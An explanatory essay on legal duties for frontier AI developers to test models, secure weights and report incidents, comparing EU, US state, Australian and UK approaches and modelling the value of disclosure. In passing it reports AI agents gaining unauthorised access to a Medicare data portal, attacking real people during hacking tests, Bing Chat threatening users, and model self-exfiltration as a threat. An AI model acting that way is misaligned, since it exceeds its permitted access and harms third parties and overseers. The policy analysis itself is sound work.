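# Mandatory testing, security standards and incident reporting for AI developers

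## What the three duties are and where they already apply

Governments have begun to impose three legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models: to test what the models can do, to secure them against theft, and to report incidents to the authorities. Until 2025, companies that did these things mostly did so because they had promised to. As of early December 2026, the European Union and California have laws in force, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia has announced duties that its parliament has yet to enact. The US federal government and the United Kingdom still rely largely on companies' cooperation.

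A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and plan an experiment, whereas an older kind of system might only read X-rays. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, but none of them would qualify today. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and there are only a handful at any time. Laws usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer knows that figure before it knows what the model can do. But computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, as Schuett and colleagues point out.

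Testing means running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. For example, evaluators might build an imitation company network, give the model ordinary hacking tools, and record how far it gets without human help. They would then repeat the exercise with the safeguards switched on to see whether the model refuses. The hard part is elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model may not show until testers try better prompts, extra software or further training. If testers make too little effort, the results can be falsely reassuring, so outsiders can learn little from a score unless the developer also discloses how hard the testers tried.

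Securing a model mostly means guarding its weights, the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, remove its protections, and avoid nearly all the cost of training. A developer might keep the weights on machines that block large outgoing transfers, and require two employees to approve any copy, so that one bribed or careless engineer cannot leak them. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, note that European rules also treat a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat.

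The third duty is to report incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal linked to Australia's public health insurance. According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, OpenAI told the government only months later. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the effect on the systems as minor but called both the access and the delay "completely unacceptable". A reporting duty specifies in advance whom the developer must tell about an incident, how soon, and what the report must contain.

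Each duty produces material that someone outside the company can check, such as test results, security records or incident reports. "Evidence production" means creating, keeping and handing over that material, and a law can require it in general or specific terms.

### Promises, principles and rules

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to adopt policies for managing severe risks. A company that later dropped its policy might be embarrassed, but breaking the promise would not itself be illegal.

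A binding principle has legal force but leaves open how to comply. Schuett and colleagues give the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A specific rule requires or forbids a particular act, such as requiring developers to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. They compare this to driving, where "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle and a 70 mph speed limit is a rule. Most real requirements fall between the two, and a single law can contain requirements of varying specificity.

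The main argument for rules is that they make enforcement easier. A company knows beforehand what it must do, and an inspector can check fairly easily whether it did. But whoever writes a rule must first know what the right behaviour is. If the risk changes, the rule may keep requiring the wrong thing, and companies may comply only on paper or look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the carmaker gamed its emissions tests.

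Principles suit a field in which nobody yet knows the best method. They put the burden of finding one on the companies, which have the specialists and the inside knowledge, and they allow for better methods later. But they leave companies less certain of what they must do, and the regulator has the harder job of judging each case instead of checking it against a list. It can also become less clear who is responsible, since the company makes the first decision about what the law requires of it.

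Schuett and colleagues then ask how exact each kind of requirement should be, and their answers differ across the three duties:

- Testing requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. The authors describe evaluation as more art than science, and the best way to draw out a model's abilities varies from one model to the next.
- Requirements to hand over information, incident reports included, can be quite specific. Governments know roughly which categories they need, and companies have commercial reasons to hold back.
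- Security belongs in the middle. Much depends on the details of each company's systems, but national security agencies have long experience of determined attackers and can help write the standard.

This seems broadly right, though it dates from 2024 and the part about testing now needs a qualification. The EU's Code of Practice sets out how a developer can comply with the EU AI Act. Kodama and Chen say the Code focuses on the conditions under which evaluators work, such as their access to the model and its documentation, their time before release, their computing power and their staff. It does not prescribe a fixed set of tests. Drafters can therefore set exact rules for how testing is done while the tests themselves are still changing.

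The preference for principles also rests on assumptions that a critic could reject. One is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they could design them. Another is that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. The authors concede that this could support either approach, since a company that nobody trusts to interpret a principle may be just as ready to game a rule. Their recommendation therefore depends on close oversight, without which a binding principle is worth little more than a promise. Regulators and independent third parties must monitor how companies interpret the principles, possibly with officials stationed in developers' offices, and governments must urgently hire people able to do this.

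Regulation can also become looser over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. The parallel with AI is imperfect because, as Schuett and colleagues observe, nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry did, which is not true of AI regulators.

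### Operating requirements, process and substance

A duty is an operating requirement if a company must meet it to develop or offer a model lawfully. This need not involve a licence, which the developer would have to wait for an official to approve. A developer may be free to proceed without approval, but it breaks the law if it has not met the duty.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, covering its capabilities, its intended uses and what they found when they assessed catastrophic risk. A developer that releases a model without the report breaks the law, even if the model never harms anyone. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and manage severe risks, and Kodama and Chen stress that the commitments in it become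 legally binding. The state can therefore enforce promises that companies wrote themselves, with very little drafting by the legislature, though cautious company lawyers may respond by promising less.

All this is process regulation, meaning rules on how a developer must investigate, document and report. Substantive regulation governs what a model may be or do. Schuett and colleagues mention substantive options such as a list of capabilities that no model may have, or a ceiling on the computing power used in training. The difference matters most when a test reveals an alarming ability. Under a pure process law, a developer that has tested properly and disclosed the result has complied, and the law does not by itself stop the release. Security fits this distinction less neatly, because a duty to describe one's protections is process regulation, while a duty to withstand a given class of attacker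 requires a result, though one that concerns the company's defences rather than the model's behaviour.

Whether a requirement is procedural or substantive is separate from how precise it is. For example, "Systems should be safe and secure" is substantive but vague, while "Evaluate before release" is procedural and fairly precise.

### From the 2023 order to the laws of 2026

The first binding attempt in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government, including on the results of their safety tests. The requirements covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its method of identifying frontier models by training compute survived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think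 tank's comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks, treats the order as the first internationally influential document in the field and finds that most of the state bills that followed used its compute threshold.

California's legislature next passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have placed duties on developers, the operators of the computing clusters they train on, and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025 and recommended transparency, third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

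SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, followed that report in part. It kept the disclosure duties and left out the shutdown requirement. A clause added in July 2025 would have required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text only requires them to say whether they used one. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Anthropic endorsed the final version, and Brookings reports that OpenAI and Google did not oppose it, though both pressed for a federal law to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Much of the statute requires practices that the big companies already claimed to follow, which helps explain the mild reception.

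New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, negotiators had brought it close to California's law and removed mandatory outside evaluation. Illinois went further. A CSIS survey that runs to June 2026 lists the state's SB 315 as recently approved, with its requirement to use third-party evaluators intact.

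The US federal government meanwhile moved against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override those it considers cumbersome. In April, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led the administration to briefly consider a government review before release. The order issued in June created only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government early access to their models. CAISI, the US body that evaluates frontier models, already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and during the spring it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government still used compulsory powers on 12 June, when it used export controls to temporarily block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and to Fable, another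 Anthropic model. Export controls restrict who may use a model but do not oblige a developer to test one or to report an incident.

Elsewhere, governments moved more clearly towards binding rules in 2026. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places four duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The Code of Practice that details these duties is voluntary, but a developer that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

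Australia changed course most sharply. It had relied on voluntary instruments since 2019, and as late as August 2025 an interim report from its Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) traces the reversal to a speech on 15 July 2026, in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory national AI standards and legislation early in 2027. The Medicare breach came to light after that speech, so it cannot explain the reversal, but it clearly shaped what followed. A government review of the breach made 18 recommendations, and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Albanese accepted all of them on 10 November.

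On the same day his government announced six safety and security duties for frontier companies "seeking to operate in the country", in the words of EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That phrase makes them operating requirements in the plainest sense. From the accounts by Xinhua and White, the companies would have to:

1. publish a safety and security framework and keep it up to date;
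2. assess the risks of their models;
3. take steps to reduce those risks;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment;
6. notify the government rapidly of incidents.

The division into six follows press descriptions, and the bill may use a different one. White, for instance, mentions risk reduction as a purpose of the published frameworks but not clearly as a separate duty. The legislation is not yet in place, though some coverage implies that it is. Mills (2026) expects it only in early 2027, despite using the title *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, and EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing it.

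### Where each regime stands

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Touches" covers both regimes that impose a duty directly and regimes that only require a company to describe what it does and then follow that description.

| Regime | Date | Status | Responsible body | Duties it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Binding; enforcement powers since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Testing, security, reporting |
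| EU Code of Practice | Signatories expected to comply since August 2025 | Voluntary to sign; one route to compliance with the Act | AI Office | Testing, security, reporting |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Binding, in force | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | Reporting directly; testing and security mainly through the developer's published framework |
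| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | New York State authorities | As in California, with a more detailed framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | Approved | Illinois state authorities | Testing, including by third parties; security; reporting |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Federal government, with CAISI as evaluator | Testing |
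| US testing framework | August 2026 | Voluntary | Federal government | Testing |
| White House statement | 9 October 2026 | A statement, without the force of a statute | White House | Reporting |
| Australia's six duties | Announced 10 November 2026 | Planned; not yet law | A new AI safety regulator, working with Australia's AI Safety Institute | Testing, security, reporting |
| United Kingdom | None | No such law | UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Testing, by agreement with developers |

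Sources disagree about when California's SB 53 takes effect. CSIS mentions in passing that it would apply from January 2027. Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, describe it as already governing developers and attribute the 2027 date to New York's law, which is almost certainly correct.

Of the three duties, incident reporting has depended most on legislation. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found risk assessment in all of them and security measures in all except Anthropic's proposal. Incident reporting appeared in most of the legislation, but neither the Seoul commitments nor Anthropic's proposal reliably included it. But the Michigan bill, which was still far from passage in mid-2026, would let developers decide whether and how to report.

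## Why oblige developers to produce evidence

The legislators who wrote these laws had little evidence about how dangerous frontier models were. Rules based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if a government waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

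Early mistakes can also last. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify* that premature rules may entrench policies that do not work. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as an example of lasting mistakes to argue for acting early. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines connected to the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Researchers had long known of such weaknesses, but the basic design was already in place, and many of the gaps survived when the internet became a commercial network. The example also supports caution about regulation, since a bad rule can be as hard to remove as these flaws were.

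*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who would rather wait before regulating AI. Members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

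One reply is that people can foresee some disasters that have never happened. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives the example of Mount St Helens, where geologists were fairly confident of an eruption although the volcano had been quiet for over a century. Those geologists could take measurements on the mountain, but outsiders cannot measure an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

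The dilemma has eased for some risks because they are no longer hypothetical. Singer and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But evidence about this year's models is only a limited guide to next year's, and a government may face the same choice again with each new capability.

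### Why waiting does not produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that the lack of evidence is itself a reason to regulate. Their argument comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers hold much of the evidence about their models and choose what to release.
2. The evidence that does reach the public is skewed.
3. Waiting does not correct the skew, because the companies that could correct it often benefit from it.
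4. A government can require companies to investigate and report before it knows how large the risks are.
5. So the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence.

For the first premise, they cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant released in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Nobody came to harm, and Microsoft fixed the problem. But it never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind the behaviour, which other developers could have learned from. The California report also cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on how much they disclosed. On average, they scored 31% for disclosing what they did to reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release.

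The second premise rests on six kinds of skew:

- **Selective disclosure.** Companies publish what suits them, as with Bing Chat.
- **Ease of measurement.** Researchers can easily find openly prejudiced statements and train a model not to make them. The same model may still associate groups of people with different traits in ways that are much harder to detect.
- **Lack of precedent.** A harm that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches made engineers more willing to neglect warnings before the tenth.
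- **Narrow membership.** Researchers come disproportionately from a few countries and groups, and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India.
- **Research values.** An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that they mentioned performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles.
- **Industry ties.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023, and most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies.

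Legal duties would not correct all of these skews. A duty to disclose would directly address the first, and a duty to report near misses would help with the third. But if developers design the tests, their staff will still bring their own values and blind spots to them. A testing duty could even worsen the second skew by drawing money and attention towards whatever has a convenient score.

The third premise depends on history. Casper and colleagues describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook", in which an industry casts doubt on the science and then asks for more research before anyone acts. They ask readers to guess the origins of three similar-sounding passages, which come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and the 2024 letter to Newsom. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand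 for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The California report has the stronger evidence, because it compares what companies knew with what they told the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns suggesting otherwise. "Doubt is our product", one executive said. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as speculative. Much of the tobacco evidence did come out, but it took decades of lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement worth at least $200bn over its first 25 years.

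An honest sceptic and a lobbyist may both ask for more data, so similar wording does not show similar motives. Some commenters on a draft of the California report objected that AI companies publish safety reports and frameworks, and so cooperate far more than tobacco companies did. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume the same motives. The argument does not depend on bad faith, because it requires only that a company with unfavourable results has a reason to keep them private, which is true of almost any company.

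The fourth premise relies on the distinction between process and substantive regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on a food ingredient. But they say it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as a requirement to label what the food contains. This is convincing for light duties like registering a model, but less so for months of testing or an outside assessment before release, where a legislature needs some idea of whether the information justifies the burden.

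### What developers would have to write down

Casper and colleagues propose 15 objectives, none of which depends on a view about which risks are real. The first is a public institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Nine more concern what developers must register or document:

- the existence of each frontier system, whether or not the company releases it;
- its intended uses and basic facts such as its scale;
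- the company's own risk assessments;
- independent risk assessments;
- plans to reduce risks to society;
- monitoring after release;
- security measures, described without giving away anything useful to an attacker;
- computing resources;
- procedures for shutting systems down.

Two objectives concern access to these documents. The government would see them in full and the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The last three objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, the EU was credited with fully meeting nine of the 15 objectives. The United States was credited with fully meeting only one, for having a testing institute.

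Much of the intended effect comes from lawsuits. In many court cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents, so a company that has written down a danger and ignored it is in a worse position than one that never wrote anything down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about this, and cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, as a precedent. They argue that the threat of a lawsuit encourages companies to keep dangers out of their records unless they have a duty to document them. If they do, the records will exist anyway, and the safest course is to deal with what they reveal. They call this the "7D effect", after a deliberately long phrase about the "discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds".

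*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the failure that a duty to produce evidence is meant to prevent. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, even as companies followed the formal procedures. The paper also uses a 1932 American case to explain why comparing documents could matter in court. A tugboat's owner was liable for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs did without one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court that could read several developers' safety records could make the same kind of comparison. Kierans and colleagues expect good records to reduce careful companies' legal exposure, so the threat of liability should fall mainly on careless ones.

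A company required to write a risk assessment can have its lawyers make it as vague as possible and still comply. Casper and colleagues recognise that such documents need outside scrutiny to be more than a formality.

They also answer two objections. The first is that 15 requirements are too many. They reply that process rules are usually less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list. This makes the duties look manageable, but if the companies keep their word, it is unclear what a law would add.

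The second objection is that information gathered now will lead to stricter regulation or liability later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuades policymakers, and they say a democracy should not need protection from information about what it consumes. This is a good answer to anyone who fears justified regulation, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects regulators to misread an ambiguous test.

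### How much to compel

Seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* in 2024. It said governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticised its proposed milestones as too vague to act on, and pointed out that five of the 17 academics had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

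The two groups now disagree less. By July 2025 the same 17 academics, joined by three co-authors, were urging governments to speed up the production of evidence instead of waiting for it. They wanted the law to require large companies to disclose more about their safety practices. But they asked governments only to create incentives for testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would allow a requirement.

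The California report, which shares its lead writers with that group, takes a similar position. It recommends that companies publish information under clear standards and that outsiders verify it, an approach it calls "trust but verify". But it does not endorse any particular bill, and in at least two places it relies less on compulsion than the group does.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the law could require developers to have an independent body assess their models. The California report considers independent assessment essential, but its main concrete proposal is to protect researchers who choose to test models. Many companies' terms of service allow them to ban or sue such researchers. Legal protection would bring in more people and more points of view, but volunteers generally can't test a model until the company has made it available.

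The other is incident reporting, which the report would make compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. Only a narrow set of harms would be reportable initially, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones. The report also suggests exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary. This seems a mistake, because incident reports are most useful for revealing what the tests missed, and the exemption would remove evidence that testing cannot replace.

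American constitutional law is another reason for restraint, because a duty to disclose can count as compelled speech. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold such a duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. A law requiring test results and dates would therefore be easier to defend in court than one requiring a company's opinion on whether a risk is acceptable.

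The report also describes cases in which regulation worked well, including seat belts, building codes and pesticides. Seat belts and building codes are weak precedents for a duty to produce evidence, because the law requires a known safety measure. Pesticides are a closer precedent, because regulators evaluate them through toxicity studies and reassess them as scientific knowledge changes.

### What a test is worth

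A test has value if its result could change what somebody does. Suppose a new model has a 4% chance of being dangerous, a dangerous model would cause $10bn of harm, and a safeguard costing $0.5bn would prevent all of that harm.

Without a test, the expected harm is 4% of $10bn, or $0.4bn. The safeguard costs more than that, so nobody buys it, and society bears the expected loss.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 40 are dangerous and 960 are safe. The test flags 32 of the dangerous models and 96 of the safe ones, a total of 128. A quarter of these are dangerous, so the expected harm from each flagged model is $2.5bn, and the safeguard is clearly worth buying. The other 872 models pass. Only eight of them are dangerous, so the expected harm from each model that passes is about $0.09bn, and these models go without the safeguard.

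The average cost per model then has two parts:

- Safeguards for flagged models: 12.8% × $0.5bn = $0.064bn.
- Harm from dangerous models that the test missed: 0.8% × $10bn = $0.08bn.

Together they come to $0.144bn. The test has reduced the expected cost by $0.256bn, which is the most that anyone should pay for it. Weaker tests are worth much less:

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models cleared | Expected cost | Most the test is worth |
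|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $0.020bn | $0.380bn |
| 80% | 90% | $0.144bn | $0.256bn |
| 40% | 90% | $0.296bn | $0.104bn |
| 80% | 50% | $0.336bn | $0.064bn |
| 50% | 60% | $0.400bn | Nothing |

The last test does better than chance but is worthless here. A model it flags has slightly less than a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the expected harm remains just below the price of the safeguard and nobody acts on the result.

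A test can also do damage if people trust it too much. Suppose the chance that a model is dangerous is 6%. The expected harm is then $0.6bn per model, so it makes sense to buy the safeguard for every model, at $0.5bn each. Now suppose developers adopt a test that everyone believes catches 80% of dangerous models, but that catches only 20% because the testers made little effort to draw out what the models could do. It still clears 90% of safe models. People stop buying safeguards for the models that pass, and the expected cost per model rises from $0.5bn without the test to $0.533bn with it, almost all of it from dangerous models that the test missed.

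The Center for AI Policy argues that duties to analyse and report would be justified even if current evaluations were "no better than junk". That is right only if the reports reveal how poor the evaluations are.

The example also shows why a developer might not run a worthwhile test voluntarily. The $10bn of harm falls on society. If the developer expects to pay for only $1bn of it, its expected loss from a flagged model is $0.25bn, less than the cost of the safeguard. It would ignore the warning, so the test is worth nothing to it. The developer would act on a flag for financial reasons alone only if it expected to pay more than $2bn, a fifth of the harm.

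### Whether silence gives bad news away

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the steps. The company with the best result discloses it to stand out. Its audience can then infer that every silent company has a worse result, so the company with the second-best result discloses too. This continues until every company has disclosed. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

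This "unravelling" often fails in practice, so a government can't rely on treating an AI developer's silence as an admission. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, observe that many restaurants with an A for hygiene do not display it, and that some places have made display compulsory. They argue that boasting can look like a sign of insecurity. They also list explanations from earlier research, for instance that a company may fear helping its competitors or that the audience may not understand what silence implies.

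The explanation that matters most for AI comes from the economist Ronald Dye, who proposed it in 1985. Unravelling requires the audience to know that the company has a result. If outsiders cannot tell whether a developer ran a test, its silence may only mean that it did not run one.

When outsiders do not know which developers have tested their models, developers with bad results can hide them by staying silent. Suppose that models have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that half of all developers have run the test that reveals their score. A developer with a score of 90 can stay silent and blend in with the untested developers, whose average score is 50. Outsiders allow for this and assume that a silent developer has a score of 58.6, the true average for the silent group. A tested developer gains by disclosing only if its score is lower than that, so the worst 41% of tested developers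 hide their results. Even if 90% of developers run the test, the worst 24% of them can still hide. Everyone discloses only if outsiders know that every developer has run the test.

A duty to test therefore helps even without a duty to disclose, because companies can no longer explain their silence by saying they have not tested. A duty to disclose does not help in the same way on its own. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that choose whether to pay to learn how harmful their products are, and find that a duty to disclose alone makes them less willing to find out.

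To illustrate with the risk scores, suppose each point of perceived risk costs a developer $1m in sales. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume an untested developer has a risk score of 58.6, so it loses $58.6m. A tested developer can publish a good score or hide a bad one, and loses $41.4m on average. The test is therefore worth $17.2m to the developer.

Now suppose the law requires disclosure but not testing, and developers obey. Outsiders take silence as proof that a developer has not tested, and assume an average score of 50. A developer that does test must publish whatever it finds, which on average is also 50. The expected loss is $50m either way, so the developer has no reason to pay for the test. In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, information still has some value because companies can adjust their prices to what they learn, but it has less value than under voluntary disclosure.

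They conclude that either system can be better for society, because companies with a duty to disclose reveal more of what they know but learn less in the first place. They also conclude that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should require disclosure. This is the economic case for requiring companies both to investigate and to disclose what they find.

No government has perfect control, and companies may test only what the rules specify. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to fire but not for poisonous smoke. A testing duty for AI could be just as narrow. But governments, unlike private certifiers, can compel testimony and demand documents to find out what a company knows.

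The model also suggests an alternative to both duties, strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know about the risk, so a duty to disclose makes no difference in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model. This assumes that the company can pay, but Kierans and colleagues warn that a catastrophe caused by AI, like a nuclear accident, could exceed an industry's ability to compensate the victims.

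All these models also assume that the people who learn of bad results are the ones at risk, which is the weakest point in applying them to AI. A business that buys a model to write software has little reason to avoid it even if a stranger might use it to make a weapon. If customers do not punish bad results, they will not punish silence either, and the market pressure behind unravelling largely disappears. This strengthens the case for a legal duty, and it means the evidence must reach a government, which can act on behalf of people who never bought the product.

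### When evidence replaces action

A government can collect good evidence and not act on it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that California's law does not require a developer to reduce a risk it has identified. In the worked example, all of the $0.256bn comes from buying the safeguard after a bad result. If nobody buys it, the expected loss goes back to $0.4bn, plus the cost of the test.

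The history of tobacco supports this objection. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet. The California report recounts that tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Weak federal regulation then overrode stronger state efforts, so a requirement to inform smokers helped to block measures that the information might have prompted. A federal AI law that copied SB 53 and overrode stricter state laws could do the same.

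Disclosure rules also appeal to politicians for reasons unrelated to whether the rules work. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), who support such rules, say in *Disclosure* that governments often adopt them as an attractive alternative to harder regulation, despite having little data on their effects. They also describe "moral licensing", in which an adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest feels freer to act on it. A developer that has published a worrying test result might also feel that it has done its part, though the paper did not study that case.

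But their review also contains evidence against the objection. Disclosure often changes the behaviour of the company that discloses, even when the intended readers pay little attention. An American rule requiring employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals seems to have influenced employers' decisions more than workers'. It had more effect where a union could interpret the information and act on it. A duty to produce evidence can therefore lead to action the law does not prescribe, but this is more likely when a capable organisation reads the reports and has some power over the company.

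Bommasani and colleagues call transparency "necessary but insufficient" and take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", where disclosure replaces real change. They recommend publishing the information widely and planning in advance how to use it. Singer and colleagues likewise regard SB 53 as a first step that should not be "the final chapter". Neither recommendation guarantees further steps, but a legislature can make them more likely if its first law allows for stricter rules later and states which official must respond to a bad result, and by when.

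## Whether voluntary testing and disclosure are enough

Britain is the clearest example of a government that relies on developers' cooperation. Since November 2023, its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier models before release, although it has no legal power to make companies share them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this testing, but warns that its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill and has come under threat.

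In March 2025 the institute's director said that developers shared unreleased models because they wanted to know about any dangers in their own software (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). If that motive is enough to keep them sharing, a law would only require what they already do.

### The case against compulsion

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), UK AISI set out what it thinks frontier developers need to do better. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and would rather work with them to develop good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It considers this urgent because AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices for managing them, and because risks now appear during development.

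An opponent of mandates can argue that if current practice is already behind the technology, a legislature that copies it into a statute will lock in outdated practices.

The AI Security Institute's experience shows that an organisation can change quickly without a law. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. Australia's six duties, by comparison, are unlikely to become law before 2027. The incident also shows that testing for dangerous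 abilities can itself be dangerous, and a legal duty would mean more such testing.

The argument about speed is much stronger against detailed rules on testing methods than against a duty to tell the government when an agent has broken into somebody's computer, since that duty does not go out of date when the methods improve.

On the BBC on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He feared that a country that legislated alone might find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also said that domestic legislation alone would not remove the dangers (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks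 go away*). Officials reportedly fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. If both fears came true, Britain would lose the tests it now runs and gain only the power to require tests of models that are not offered there.

This is a serious argument for a country that depends on foreign developers, but it concerns Britain's bargaining power and doesn't settle whether companies disclose enough. It is no reason for the US Congress to hold back, or for California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Avoiding legislation doesn't guarantee access either. Britain had no frontier AI law in June, when US export controls cut non-US citizens off from Mythos and Fable. Australia will be a better test of Reynolds's prediction, because it has less than half of Britain's population and plans to legislate anyway.

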